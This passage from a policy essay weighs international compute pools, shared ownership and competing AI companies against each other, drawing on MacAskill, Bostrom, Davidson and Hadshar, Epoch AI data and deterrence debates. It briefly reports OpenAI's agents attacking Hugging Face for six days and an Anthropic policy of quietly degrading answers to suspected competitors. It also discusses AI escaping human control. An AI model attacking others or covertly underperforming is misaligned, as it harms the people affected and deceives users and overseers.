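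The European Union is closer to building a small pool. In 2025 it set out plans for up to five AI gigafactories, data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each, with public and private investors sharing the cost. Several democracies would help decide who gets to use them. But the plan does not stop anyone else from training frontier models. The gigafactories would give Europeans some independence from an American pool, but no control over it.

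American chip policy also shows how little partners can rely on terms set by one country. Just before leaving office, the Biden administration published a rule that sorted every country into three groups and placed almost no restrictions on a small set of close allies. By May 2025, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) explained, the Trump administration had signalled that it would repeal the rule before it took effect. A treaty with shared hardware would be harder to reverse.

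### Shared ownership without state control

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes spreading power through shareholders instead of governments. One or more companies would develop AGI and let people, funds and governments worldwide buy shares. The host government would regulate the companies but promise not to nationalise them. Bostrom calls this "basically the status quo" with stronger protections, and says he does not propose it with great conviction.

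He thinks established property law may hold up better under pressure than an institution invented for AGI. Rich and powerful people in many countries would also lose money if the host government seized the company, so they would have a reason to resist. The company and the government could each check the other, whereas a national project might give the same people both kinds of power.

Bostrom also argues that his model would be fairer. He uses the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone owns the same amount and close to 1 if one person owns everything. If Americans, who make up 4.2 percent of humanity, shared a national project equally and foreigners had no part in it, the coefficient would be about 0.96. He estimates that worldwide stock ownership is slightly more equal, with a coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92. However, citizens don't have to buy their votes as shareholders do.

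A few people can also hold most of the votes in a widely owned company. Bostrom describes class A shares with one vote each and class C shares, which might go to founders, with 1,000 votes each. If class C made up 1 percent of the shares and class A the rest, the holders of class C would have 91 percent of the votes. Bostrom would like voting rights to be widely spread too, but investors would have to insist on it. He also allows for a version in which there is a single company and the government holds back its competitors, which would remove another check.

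| Arrangement | Who decides | Who hosts the hardware | Who benefits | Does it pool compute? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill's project | Member states, by share | Half in the US, half in other founding states | Investors, plus a reserved share for states that follow the rules | Yes, for frontier training |
| Multinational AGI Consortium | Member states, under no stated voting rule | A neutral country | All signatories | Yes, for frontier training |
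| Chips for Peace | Each state, under common standards | Companies in each state | Members, especially poorer ones | No, it coordinates supply and rules |
| Entente | Each allied government | Each ally and its companies | Allies and countries that join them | No, it coordinates supply and strategy |
| Open Global Investment | Shareholders, within the host's laws | Companies, preferably in several countries | Shareholders, and states through tax | Only in the single-company version, under private control |
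| Pax Silica | Each participating government | Each participant and its companies | Participants | No, it coordinates supply |
| EU gigafactories | EU bodies, participating states and investors | EU states | European companies, researchers and public bodies | Yes, but only a small share |

### Seizure by the host country

Voting rights give members little protection if the host country can seize the data centre by force. Half of the compute in MacAskill's project would be in the United States, which has by far the strongest armed forces among the members. To make the hardware useless to a country acting alone, he proposes giving the leaders of every founding state access to kill switches. Each state would also hold part of the encrypted model weights, which nobody could unlock without two-thirds of the founders. Bostrom suggests that data centres could run only while enough countries kept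 sending them signed messages.

Such locks protect stored weights better than a model that is already running. MacAskill also suspects that the United States would refuse to accept foreign kill switches. He mentions an alternative from Lukas Finnveden, in which each founder would own some of the chips and be able to destroy only its own. That seems much weaker, because if the partners destroyed their share after an American seizure, the president would control all the remaining chips. The partners might do better to keep their chips running as a counterweight, provided they also had a working copy of the model.

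The partners could also threaten to withhold equipment, since the United States depends on Dutch lithography machines and Taiwanese factories. MacAskill, however, would leave Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join. Forethought points out that the United States' dependence on foreign suppliers could end once it had enough chips to develop AGI. A ban on new equipment also would not disable chips that an army already holds.

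Partners therefore can't guarantee that a host will keep its word. But a host's leader would have to openly break an agreement with eight allies, instead of quietly giving an order to a domestic agency. Officials, judges and legislators at home would see the breach, and that would deter a leader who still needed them or the allies.

### Delay during an attack

A country under attack may not have time to consult eight others. To address this, MacAskill proposes limiting the partners' influence to a few decisions. Forethought argues that this would secure most of the benefits of an international project while letting the United States run it day to day, with less bureaucracy. Intelsat's 60-day rule is a precedent for weakening a veto when members can't agree.

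But MacAskill counts deployment as a major decision, and a government might need to deploy a new model to stop an attack. Sixty days would be far too long, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for only six days. Members could agree in advance that any of them may use certain defensive systems in an emergency, but then a leader could declare an emergency to get around the partners. An exception limited to patching software or blocking intrusions would be fairly safe, but one for any use that a president called defence would remove most of the protection the partners provide.

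### Power over countries outside

Even if no leader captured the pool, its members could use it to dominate everyone else. MacAskill admits the founding group he proposes is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population. Countries that broke the project's training limits would lose all AI-related trade, and the members would decide who had broken the limits. He accepts this because he doubts the United States would join a more equal arrangement.

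To make the bargain less one-sided, he would give countries that follow the rules a share of the profits, access to some models and a promise that the project won't use AI to violate their sovereignty. He would reserve 10 percent of ownership for these countries, with half divided equally among them and half divided by population. They could easily verify that they had received the money, but the promise is worth less because they would have no way to enforce it against a project that had become far stronger than they were.

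Forethought defends leaving autocracies out. Going from one ruler to a coalition that represents 100 million people multiplies the number represented by 100 million, while going from hundreds of millions to all eight billion multiplies it by only about ten. In a survey of 24 countries, 64 percent of people said rule by a strong leader or the army would be a good way to govern, compared with 31 percent in the countries most likely to join the project. These figures give some reason to prefer a democratic coalition if the alternative is a dictator. But they give little reassurance to the billions of people outside the coalition, because it could ignore their interests and still be democratic at home.

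MacAskill supports an international project only tentatively. He worries that such an unusual institution would make worse decisions than its rivals, and that bureaucracy could let competitors overtake it or cause it to lose control of its AI. Including more countries could also make secrets harder to keep. In a note to Forethought's other edition of the proposal, he says he has become more hesitant since first writing it. He now thinks it more likely that AI will have a fairly modest effect on the pace of AI research, and that ordinary commercial incentives will lead companies to make their systems behave as intended. He also worries that a shared pool would concentrate power more than well-regulated private development would, because a single project would be one centre of control even if nine governments ran it.

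## The case for leaving compute in several hands under public rules

Some people share MacAskill's worry that nine governments could still amount to one centre of control, and so reject pools altogether. They would leave compute with competing companies and have governments set the rules. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar make a detailed case for this in Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024, updated March 2025). The note is about merging Western AGI projects rather than about compute, but a merged project would need most of the compute that its rivals now use.

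### Why competition may work better than promises

Davidson and Hadshar think a merger of AI developers would remove the people best placed to catch wrongdoing. Engineers at a rival company know how a model should behave, have their own models to compare it with, and gain if they expose a competitor. Competition also gives each developer a reason to show customers that its AI serves them rather than the developer.

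Everyone outside a single central project would also get worse AI. Competing companies sell better models sooner and for less because their customers can go elsewhere. The managers of a single project could keep their best models for themselves. Davidson and Hadshar have in mind systems far more useful than today's chatbots, so a newspaper, court or opposition party without such systems would be at a serious disadvantage.

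Their third concern is a single project's relationship with the government. A president must divide limited time among several AI companies, but could work closely with the head of a single project. The project would gain access to the state's other resources, and the project and the government would become less independent of each other. This could happen even if the project stayed in private hands.

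Careful design could reduce all of these problems. The project could let many companies fine-tune its models (adapt them with further training) and compete to sell the results. It could publish its risk analyses, and the law could bar it from lobbying, political advertising and investing in the media. But Davidson and Hadshar consider such safeguards weaker than competition. A competing company sells access because it would otherwise lose business, while the managers of a single project would do so only because a policy required it, and that policy could change. Davidson and Hadshar also ask what would stop a powerful enough project from ignoring its checks.

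Competition also depends on policy. Companies can merge or collude, and a government can stop enforcing the antitrust laws that prevent this. Still, ending competition would be harder than changing a project's internal rules, which might take one memo, because a leader would have to move against several rich companies that would notice and resist.

### What would change their minds

Davidson and Hadshar call it "very unclear" whether centralising would be good or bad. Their best guess is that it would do more harm than good because it concentrates power. They doubt it would do much to slow dangerous racing or secure the American lead over China, and they think the government could help several companies protect their model weights.

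They list the ways they could be wrong. Perhaps only a single project could keep its weights safe, or regulators might fail to restrain racing between Western companies. China might be unable to speed up in response to a merger, which would then lengthen the American lead. Somebody might design a single project that reliably sold access and prevented a coup, though they have seen no convincing plan for one.

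They also put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 percent, though they say many people put it higher. Someone who thinks the risk is much higher could accept everything they say about power and still prefer a single project, if it made AI less likely to escape human control.

The better choice could also depend on what is politically achievable. A good single project might be possible, or several projects might be possible only in a bad form. Davidson and Hadshar point out that both arrangements need a competent American government, either to run the single project or to regulate the companies. They think the difference between good and bad versions of each arrangement matters more than the number of projects.

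Finally, Davidson and Hadshar question whether centralisation is inevitable. Aschenbrenner expects a government takeover, and others expect training to become so expensive that only one developer can afford it. Davidson and Hadshar reply that high costs imply fewer projects, but not necessarily only one. If AGI earns R in total and each project costs C, R/C projects can split the revenue equally and break even, so there is room for two whenever R is at least 2C. They also note that the government can get what it needs for defence through contracts, as it does from other suppliers.

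### Tyranny, pluralism and innovation

Opponents of central control object to it for different reasons, and a change that satisfies one opponent may not satisfy another. Some fear tyranny if a bad leader controlled the pooled compute. Stronger checks or foreign partners might address that fear.

The argument from pluralism applies even if the leader is good. When one organisation can overpower everyone else, other people keep their freedoms only because it lets them. The philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom as "non-domination", and by that definition a slave with a kind master is still unfree. Great power may also make good leaders worse. People behave decently partly because they depend on others and care what they think, and someone with overwhelming power has less need to do either. Such a position would also attract people who want power for its own sake.

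These objections apply to both a shared pool and a private monopoly. Several projects help only if they stay independent, since three companies acting together could dominate everyone else much as one company would.

Adam Thierer puts innovation first in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), written for the R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank. He argues that nobody knows in advance which ideas will work, and that companies find out by competing. If the government owned part of the industry, officials would have to choose which firms, technical methods and uses deserved support. He also sees dangers for free speech, and he rejects both outright government ownership and "soft" nationalisation through equity stakes or profit-sharing.

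Thierer's argument is strong for ordinary uses of AI, where a failed product loses its investors money but does little harm to anyone else. It is weaker for frontier training, because some of the experiments could harm people who never agreed to them. Anyone who wants frontier development to slow down may count lost innovation as a benefit. A person could also reject his economics and still oppose a pool because of the risk of tyranny.

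### Rules for several projects

The alternative to central control combines licensing, security standards, required sale of access and antitrust law. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that developers might need a central body's approval before training a much more capable model. The government would set high security standards or provide the protection itself, and antitrust law would make it harder for the leading companies to merge.

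Two further rules would stop the leading developer from getting too far ahead. It would have to sell cheap access to models almost as good as its best, and sell rival developers the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute used for its best. Effective compute counts gains from better algorithms as well as from more or faster chips.

Data from Epoch AI, which tracks the AI industry, gives an idea of how large a lead that would allow. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the training compute of frontier language models grows by a factor of four to five each year, though it has little data on closed models since early 2025. At that rate, a tenfold gap takes 17 to 20 months to open, and less if algorithms also improve. A lead of that size could still be decisive if each tenfold increase brought large new military abilities.

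The rule works only if rivals have enough compute of their own to run the models they buy. Each sale of weights would also create another place from which a spy could steal them, so the regulator would have to trade some security for a better balance of power.

Thierer would oppose much of this package. He prefers taxes and regulations that apply to every industry, whereas a body that approves training runs would let officials choose between firms. Licensing does create a central authority, but a regulator that can only refuse permission has less power than one that also holds the chips and can use them.

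The new Congress may be able to pass some of these rules. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably overcome a filibuster, although overriding a veto would be hard. He expects support from both parties for requiring companies to protect model weights, and sees signs of it for whistleblower protection and mandatory incident reports. He says four in five Americans want to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development.

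The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, may go further. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting it to require audits when companies use AI systems to help build new models. These measures would make companies safer and easier to watch, but they would not force the leading company to share its models with competitors.

### How few companies hold the chips

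The main objection to leaving compute in several hands is that a few companies already own most of it. According to Epoch AI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google alone owned about 25 percent of AI compute, the equivalent of roughly five million Nvidia H100 chips. All Chinese companies together owned just over 5 percent, not counting smuggled chips. Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration* (2025) points out that no country earns more than a quarter of world income and no company earns even 1 percent. Google's share of AI compute is therefore about as large as any country's share of world income.

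OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use and rent the rest from cloud companies, while Google and Meta use many of their own chips for advertising, recommendations and other work. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute the five largest frontier developers used, rather than owned, at the end of 2025.

| Developer | Compute used, in millions of H100 equivalents | 90 percent confidence interval | Rough share of working AI compute |
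|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 4% |

The last column divides each estimate by 16 million, Epoch AI's reference figure for chips in operation at the time. On that basis, the five developers used 38 percent of the total. If companies install new chips more slowly than Epoch AI assumes, only about 12 million were running, and their share was about half.

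The leading companies' share of compute could rise quickly. In an example from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20 percent of the world's compute and quadruple their supply every year while the world total triples. Their share after t years is 20% × (4/3)^t, which reaches 80 percent in just under five years. Epoch AI calls this a naive illustration, and growth on that scale would eventually require enormous increases in spending on chips. But it shows that competition could shrink to two companies without any government taking control of compute.

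Renting also makes some developers depend on their competitors. Anthropic rents chips from Google, which has its own frontier models. In 2026 Anthropic also agreed to rent one of SpaceX's large data centres and part of another for up to $15 billion a year. The owners have good commercial reasons to honour these contracts, but ending them could badly damage a rival. The same concentration would help a president who wanted to control American compute, since they could reach most of it by pressuring five companies.

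Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, objects to private control for much the same reasons that others object to a pool. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, he warns of a "permissioned frontier" where researchers can do leading work only if a few companies allow it. He describes an Anthropic policy that could quietly make some answers worse when a user seemed to be training a competing AI system. Anthropic withdrew the policy after researchers complained. Konwinski objects that the company thought the decision was its own to make.

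The case also shows a gap in the argument that competition widens access. A company wants to sell to as many customers as it can, but it has good reason not to sell to those who might become rivals. Competition alone therefore won't spread frontier AI to the people best able to challenge a leading AI company, so a legal duty to sell could matter.

Konwinski proposes a research commons in which public and charitable money would pay for frontier-scale compute that scientists from many institutions could use. He compares it to the early internet, whose designers kept its basic protocols open to anyone. He admits that the commons could not match the budgets of the largest companies. It could still train independent experts who would recognise abuse, but it would not have enough chips to counter a company or government that ignored them.

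### Company heads and heads of government

If a few people are going to hold this much power, the law constrains them more tightly when they run companies than when they run governments. Prosecutors can charge company heads, regulators can investigate them, and customers and shareholders can sue. In November 2026, the Securities and Exchange Commission was investigating whether Nvidia had misled investors, and the Justice Department was leading a criminal investigation connected with one of Nvidia's customers, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Board Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Trump Pressure* (2026). Courts can block a president's orders, but the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. United States* (2024) that former presidents have at least presumptive immunity from prosecution for official acts.

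A president who wanted to misuse AI would also start with soldiers, prosecutors and intelligence agencies under a single command. The head of a company has no army and must obey the police, and would have to build or win over some kind of force before using AI against the state.

Company heads are usually easier to remove than presidents. Intel's chief executive, Brian Krzanich, resigned in June 2018 after an investigation found that his past relationship with an employee had broken company policy. Impeachment has never removed an American president. But voters can replace a president, and they have no such power over a chief executive. A founder who holds most of the votes in a company can ignore its board, and boards answer to shareholders, who may not mind an abuse that makes money.

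Outsiders can often see more of a company than of a secret government project. Listed companies must publish accounts and announce changes of leadership, and their customers can test their products. Companies can still hide a lot behind trade secrets and confidentiality agreements, as the Anthropic policy shows. Governments have inspectors, legislative committees and freedom of information laws, but officials can avoid most of this scrutiny by classifying a military project.

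A company head is therefore the easier of the two to restrain, though mainly because the government is stronger than the company. That advantage would disappear if the company became stronger. 80,000 Hours, which researches how people can do good with their careers, describes one of Hadshar's scenarios, in which a company's AI improves so quickly that its executives come to dominate the United States and then the world. The state could no longer enforce its laws against those executives, but competitors with similar AI might be able to stop them. The number of capable projects may therefore matter more than whether companies or governments run them.

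### When the government and companies act together

All of this assumes that companies and the government can check each other. Huang's return to Nvidia shows how easily that can fail. Lau and colleagues recount that the board said on 17 November that it did not intend to bring him back, then reversed itself six days later. Trump reportedly joined a board meeting by phone to argue for him (Mollman, 2026, *Donald Trump’s Role in Jensen Huang’s Reinstatement Under Scrutiny*). Trump said afterwards, "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do" (WFTV, *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*).

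Nvidia said it had relied on assurances from senior officials that Huang was not a national security risk. Newsroom America reports that Vice President JD Vance also worked to assure the board that Huang was not facing criminal charges. An administration can also withhold such assurances, which gives a chief executive in that position a strong reason to stay on good terms with the president, even without a formal order.

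Nvidia also influenced the administration. After Huang lobbied for months, the administration agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues also describe a Commerce Department investigation into suspected smuggling by Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer. Commerce agents worked on the case for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and it then went to the Justice Department. The Commerce Department says it followed proper procedure. The New Republic's *Trump Successfully Begs for Jensen Huang’s Return*, a hostile account, adds that Trump's stake in Nvidia has grown greatly in the past couple of years.

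*The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI*, from the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, warns that when the government is a company's customer, regulator, shareholder and military partner at once, "the distinction between public and private decision-making begins to disappear". Five companies that all depended on the same president's favour would be a much weaker check than five independent ones.

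The government needed no shares to sway Nvidia's board, because export controls, criminal investigations and the president's public support were enough. The institute wants to keep the government out of the industry, but removing those powers would also remove ways to hold companies to account. It would help more to limit officials' discretion, with rules that apply to every company alike and a regulator whose decisions the courts can review. Thierer's preference for general rules makes sense even for people who don't share his faith in markets.

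Keeping Nvidia in private ownership did have one clear benefit. The company had to tell its shareholders that Huang was back, and it acknowledged the government's role in the decision the same day. Senate Democrats then promised to investigate.

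## How much a pool would add to a country's defence

Supporters of a national pool want it mainly to keep their country ahead of its rivals in AI. A pool would let one project use chips that several companies now use separately, but it wouldn't add any chips. Its value for defence therefore depends on how much time pooling saves and on how rivals respond.

### The time a pool would save

Suppose the leading project's compute grows by a factor of g every year, and a merger multiplies it by k at once. Without the merger, the project would take t years to reach the same amount, where g^t = k, so the merger saves ln k / ln g years. If k is 4 and g is 5, the merger saves 0.86 years, or about 10 months. The project gains this time only once, because afterwards it can grow only as fast as new chips arrive.

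Current figures lead to a similar result. By Epoch AI's estimates, merging the five largest American developers at the end of 2025 would have produced a project with about 3.5 times as much compute as OpenAI, the largest of them (k ≈ 3.5). OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in each of 2024 and 2025 (g ≈ 4), so the gain is about 11 months.

The pool's advantage also depends on how its chips are used. In 2025 OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between serving customers and research, including training. If the pool did the same, it would have 3.5 times as much research compute as OpenAI. A government could double that by cutting off every customer, including OpenAI's billion or so users. But in a crisis, OpenAI might have moved all its own chips to research even without a pool. If the pool still had to keep half its chips for customers, it would have only 1.8 times as much research compute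 as OpenAI would have had alone.

| What the merger combines | k | Gain if g = 3 | Gain if g = 4 | Gain if g = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the five developers' chips, against all of OpenAI's | 1.8 | 6 months | 5 months | 4 months |
| The five developers' chips, with research and customers sharing them as now | 3.5 | 14 months | 11 months | 9 months |
| All chips owned by the five largest American cloud companies, shared in the same way | 6.5 | 20 months | 16 months | 14 months |
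| The five developers' chips, all moved to research | 7.0 | 21 months | 17 months | 15 months |

The third row assumes that these cloud companies owned 71 percent of working chips. That figure is Epoch AI's estimate of their share of all AI compute, which includes many chips that aren't used for frontier AI.

The world's stock of AI chips roughly tripled in 2025. Epoch AI expects the leading developers' growth in compute to slow towards the industry's rate once they have taken up most of the spare chips. Slower growth would make a head start last longer, but the leader would also have less compute left to gain from a merger. If two equal companies came to dominate, merging them would double the leader's compute, which would save only six months if compute were growing fourfold a year.

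Better algorithms would reduce the gain from merging the five developers. If they made each chip three times as useful every year, effective compute would grow 12-fold a year instead of fourfold, and the gain would fall from 11 months to six. But the formula doesn't count the compute that merging could save. Competing companies probably repeat many of each other's experiments, and a single project could run each one once.

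In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) made a larger estimate for Epoch AI. They assumed that the government would merge private compute and that spending would reach the Apollo programme's peak share of GDP, about $244 billion a year today. They found that such a project could carry out a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations by the end of 2027, which is 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's and about two years ahead of the trend.

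The hardware would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho thought gas plants already planned for 2027 could supply this power if the government gave the project's orders priority. They attributed about one year of the gain to the merger, which they expected to multiply the largest project's compute by four or five.

Companies have since provided much of the spending. In May 2026 Epoch AI expected the world's capital spending on AI to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion that year, about four times the Apollo-sized budget. Most of what a national project could still add is therefore the year or so gained by merging companies' compute.

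### What a merger could lose

Even that one-year figure assumes that the chips are interchangeable. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains that an "H100 equivalent" measures a chip's peak number of operations, not how well the chip does a particular job. Google's own TPU chips provide almost 4 million of the company's 5 million H100 equivalents, according to Epoch AI, and Anthropic uses large numbers of Amazon's Trainium chips. Engineers would have to adapt and retest their software before one training run could use all these different chips.

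The chips are also in different places. During training they constantly exchange results, which is much harder between distant sites than within one building. A government could build one huge site, but Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* puts the wait for Hyperion, Meta's data centre of over 1.5 gigawatts, at four to five years. Scattered sites would still be useful for smaller experiments and for running finished models.

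Berg and Ho add that developers usually test their methods on smaller runs first, which causes a delay that more chips can't fully remove. A war over Taiwan could also cut off the supply of new chips just when the government most wanted them.

The merger itself could also delay the work. If the leading project stalled for six months while lawyers, managers and engineers combined five organisations, an 11-month gain would shrink to five months. In their note for Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar also expect a single project to be more bureaucratic and perhaps less inventive. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, warns that a government that oversteps in its dealings with AI companies could slow innovation and make foreign partners distrust American technology.

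Such losses accumulate year after year. If a merged project made two-thirds as much progress as competing companies would have made, it would lose an 11-month head start in under three years. A pool therefore looks better as a short push before a brief, decisive period than as a permanent way to organise AI development.

### Protecting one project or several

Theft could wipe out a head start, as Aschenbrenner warns. *America's Superintelligence Project* claims that China has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier developer. Outsiders can't easily check this, but if it is even partly true, better security might extend the American lead more than a merger would.

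A single project would have fewer security systems to defend, more money to spend on each and easier access to the government's best protection. With several companies, a spy can target the one with the weakest security. If each of five companies had an independent 10 percent chance of losing its best model to theft in a year, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.9^5, or 41 percent. A single project would have to be about four times as likely as each company to lose its model for the overall risk of a theft to be the same, though a theft from the fifth-best company would do less harm.

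Davidson and Hadshar reply that some of the exposure depends on the number of staff. Three companies with 100 researchers each have 300 people a spy could bribe or blackmail. If the government merged them and raised the staff to 1,000 to beat China, it would have more people to watch. The added risk in this example comes from the hiring, since merging the same 300 people would only reduce the number of systems to defend. But few governments would go to the trouble of a national project and then keep it small.

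A pool would also be a more attractive target. It would hold a more capable model, and the Chinese government would take its creation as a sign that Washington thought AGI was decisive. China might then try harder to steal the model and start earlier, before the new defences were ready. Forethought therefore expects pooling to do more to keep models away from criminals and weaker states than from China.

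Those who prefer several projects also think the American government could strongly protect perhaps two to five of them. Each would have to be secure enough to resist a determined state, but not necessarily as secure as a single project would be. Strong protection seems feasible for a few companies that do their most sensitive work at a few sites, but much less feasible for dozens of companies. The number a government can protect matters a great deal, and nobody has good evidence of what it is.

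### What China might do

Aschenbrenner hopes that a larger lead would let the United States be more careful. A one-year pause for safety tests would erase a six-month lead but not a 17-month one. Forethought points out that speeding up early could therefore reduce racing later. But if leaders had created the project to beat China, they could find it politically harder to justify a pause at the crucial moment, however large the lead.

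China could also pool its compute. If a merger multiplied the leading Chinese project's compute by c, and compute grew at the same rate in both countries, the American gain would fall to ln(k/c) / ln g. When c equals k, the United States gains nothing, although both countries have put their AI in fewer hands.

China has much less compute to pool than the United States. Epoch AI puts China's share at just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute, which comes to about a million H100 equivalents, less than OpenAI alone used. Segal gives China 15 percent of the performance of the world's GPU clusters in May 2025, against about 75 percent for the United States. If China had 15 percent of the chips in operation at the time, a Chinese pool would have about 2.4 million H100 equivalents, more than OpenAI but less than the five American developers combined. The case for an American pool is considerably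 stronger if Segal's figure is the more accurate one.

All this assumes that China wants to race. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, conclude that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. They fear that an American push could start a race that the United States might lose, or that might lead to war or to humans losing control of AI.

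China could respond to a pool in ways other than copying it. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* warns that if Beijing believed American companies were close to AGI, it might act against Taiwan, where the companies' advanced chips are made, when it otherwise would not. Either country might also consider cyberattacks or physical attacks on the other's data centres.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that leaders would go that far now. Many regard superintelligence as science fiction, a cyberattack might fail, and it is hard to imagine a government risking nuclear war over research that looks harmless. But the United States was willing to take that risk in the Cuban missile crisis. Rendall and colleagues think an attack would become much more likely if one side could see that the other's AI systems were rapidly improving themselves. A national project would be easier to notice than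 the same work spread across several companies, and harder to explain as ordinary business.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that any great power would sabotage a rival's AI project before letting the rival turn a lead in AI into lasting dominance. They reject a Manhattan Project for AI because a bid for monopoly would invite this response. They want each side to be able to disable the other's most dangerous projects, and to hold back because it knows the other can do the same. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

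MAIM might arise naturally, but *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that it needs maintenance. The two countries would have to communicate and watch each other's projects closely enough to avoid attacking by mistake. They would also develop better methods of sabotage and put data centres in rural areas, where a strike would not kill civilians.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* objects that states may not be able to see the progress they are supposed to deter. Counting chips, for example, doesn't reveal a better algorithm. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* adds that nobody has clearly defined what would trigger sabotage, and that sabotage might not stop a project for long. With the stakes and uncertainty so high, either side could also quickly change its mind about whether to attack. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage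 of AI probably won’t work*, also think the comparison with nuclear deterrence fails.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, defend the idea by arguing that states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, and that good rules could at least make the threats more stable. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks the alternative is peaceful competition, but a hidden breakthrough would still be just as hard to detect.

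Two of Rendall's co-authors had already written in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that they expected deterrence to slow AI development on both sides but not stop it for good. They valued the delay, but warned that if projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Supporters of a pool want it to have this resistance, but under MAIM, protecting a US project better from hackers would make China rely more on missiles.

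### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes a dilemma for anyone who wants to race. If China can spy on an American project, it can steal enough to keep up, and if it can't, it may attack before the project succeeds. Strict security would probably also mean putting the project in very few places, so a single strike could destroy more of it.

They accept two assumptions made by supporters of racing, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. They do not try to show that superintelligence is near or that it would win wars. Under these assumptions, China would have good reason to treat an American project as a threat to its survival. It might hold back if it thought it could win the race, but then the race would be so close that the United States would have no lead that would give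 it time to work on safety.

The same assumptions also make the other dangers worse. A system strong enough to defeat any army would be catastrophic if it escaped control, and the sudden leap in capability needed for a decisive advantage would leave little time to learn how to control it. If people did keep control, the few people in charge would have the same advantage over their own country as over its enemies.

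Katzke and Futerman also argue that the two countries face a "trust dilemma", in which each prefers to hold back as long as the other does too. They deny that it is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would do better by racing whatever the other did. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

If one country thinks the other will hold back with probability p, holding back is worth 10p to it on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so it should hold back if p is above one in nine. The threshold depends on the value of being the only winner, which is 2 here. If that value were 9, a country would need to be more than 50 percent sure of the other's restraint. If it were above 10, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman set the value low because they expect war, loss of control or tyranny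 to undermine the gains from winning. Someone who expects to win safely and use the victory well would set it high.

They therefore recommend an agreement not to build superintelligence, with inspections so that each side can trust the other. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. Governments could inspect compute for this purpose without owning it.

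The dilemma is less severe if either assumption fails. If the advantage from AI grows slowly, as electricity's did, China has little reason to attack and the United States has little reason to pool its chips. Only people who accept the strongest form of the argument for racing face the full dilemma, and they are also the most likely to want a pool.

### Where the nuclear analogy fails

Much of this debate uses the language of nuclear weapons. In February 2025, the American energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that such comparisons are misdirecting AI policy.

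She accepts that the analogy is useful in one respect, because it draws attention to the danger of leaving enormous decisions to one person. Just as a president can order a nuclear strike alone, the head of a frontier company can decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. But nuclear weapons have no equivalent of releasing a powerful tool that anyone can use and improve. The damage from a released model comes not when a leader uses it, as with a nuclear weapon, but later, when some of its users turn it to crime, sabotage or the design of biological weapons.

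Even if a pool gave a country the most powerful model, that model couldn't deter every criminal with a laptop. The country would still have to protect its hospitals, banks and power stations, most of which the defence department doesn't own. Gibbons wants to give the government time to deal with the many threats from advanced AI. A longer lead could provide some of that time, but only if the government used it for protection instead of for the next training run.

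### Emergencies that need no permanent pool

Protection of this kind often needs a lot of compute for a short time. Suppose a new model could find flaws in widely used software faster than any human team. To find and repair those flaws before attackers could exploit them, defenders would need early access to the model and enough chips to run many copies of it, but the companies that train such models wouldn't need to be merged.

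If the defenders ran 10,000 copies on 30 chips each, they would need 300,000 chips. That is about 2 percent of the AI compute working worldwide at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. The government could give the job priority for a few weeks, pay the owners and then return the chips to their usual customers. Governments have given private companies emergency orders before. Berg and Ho note that the government invoked the Defense Production Act over 100 times during the COVID pandemic.

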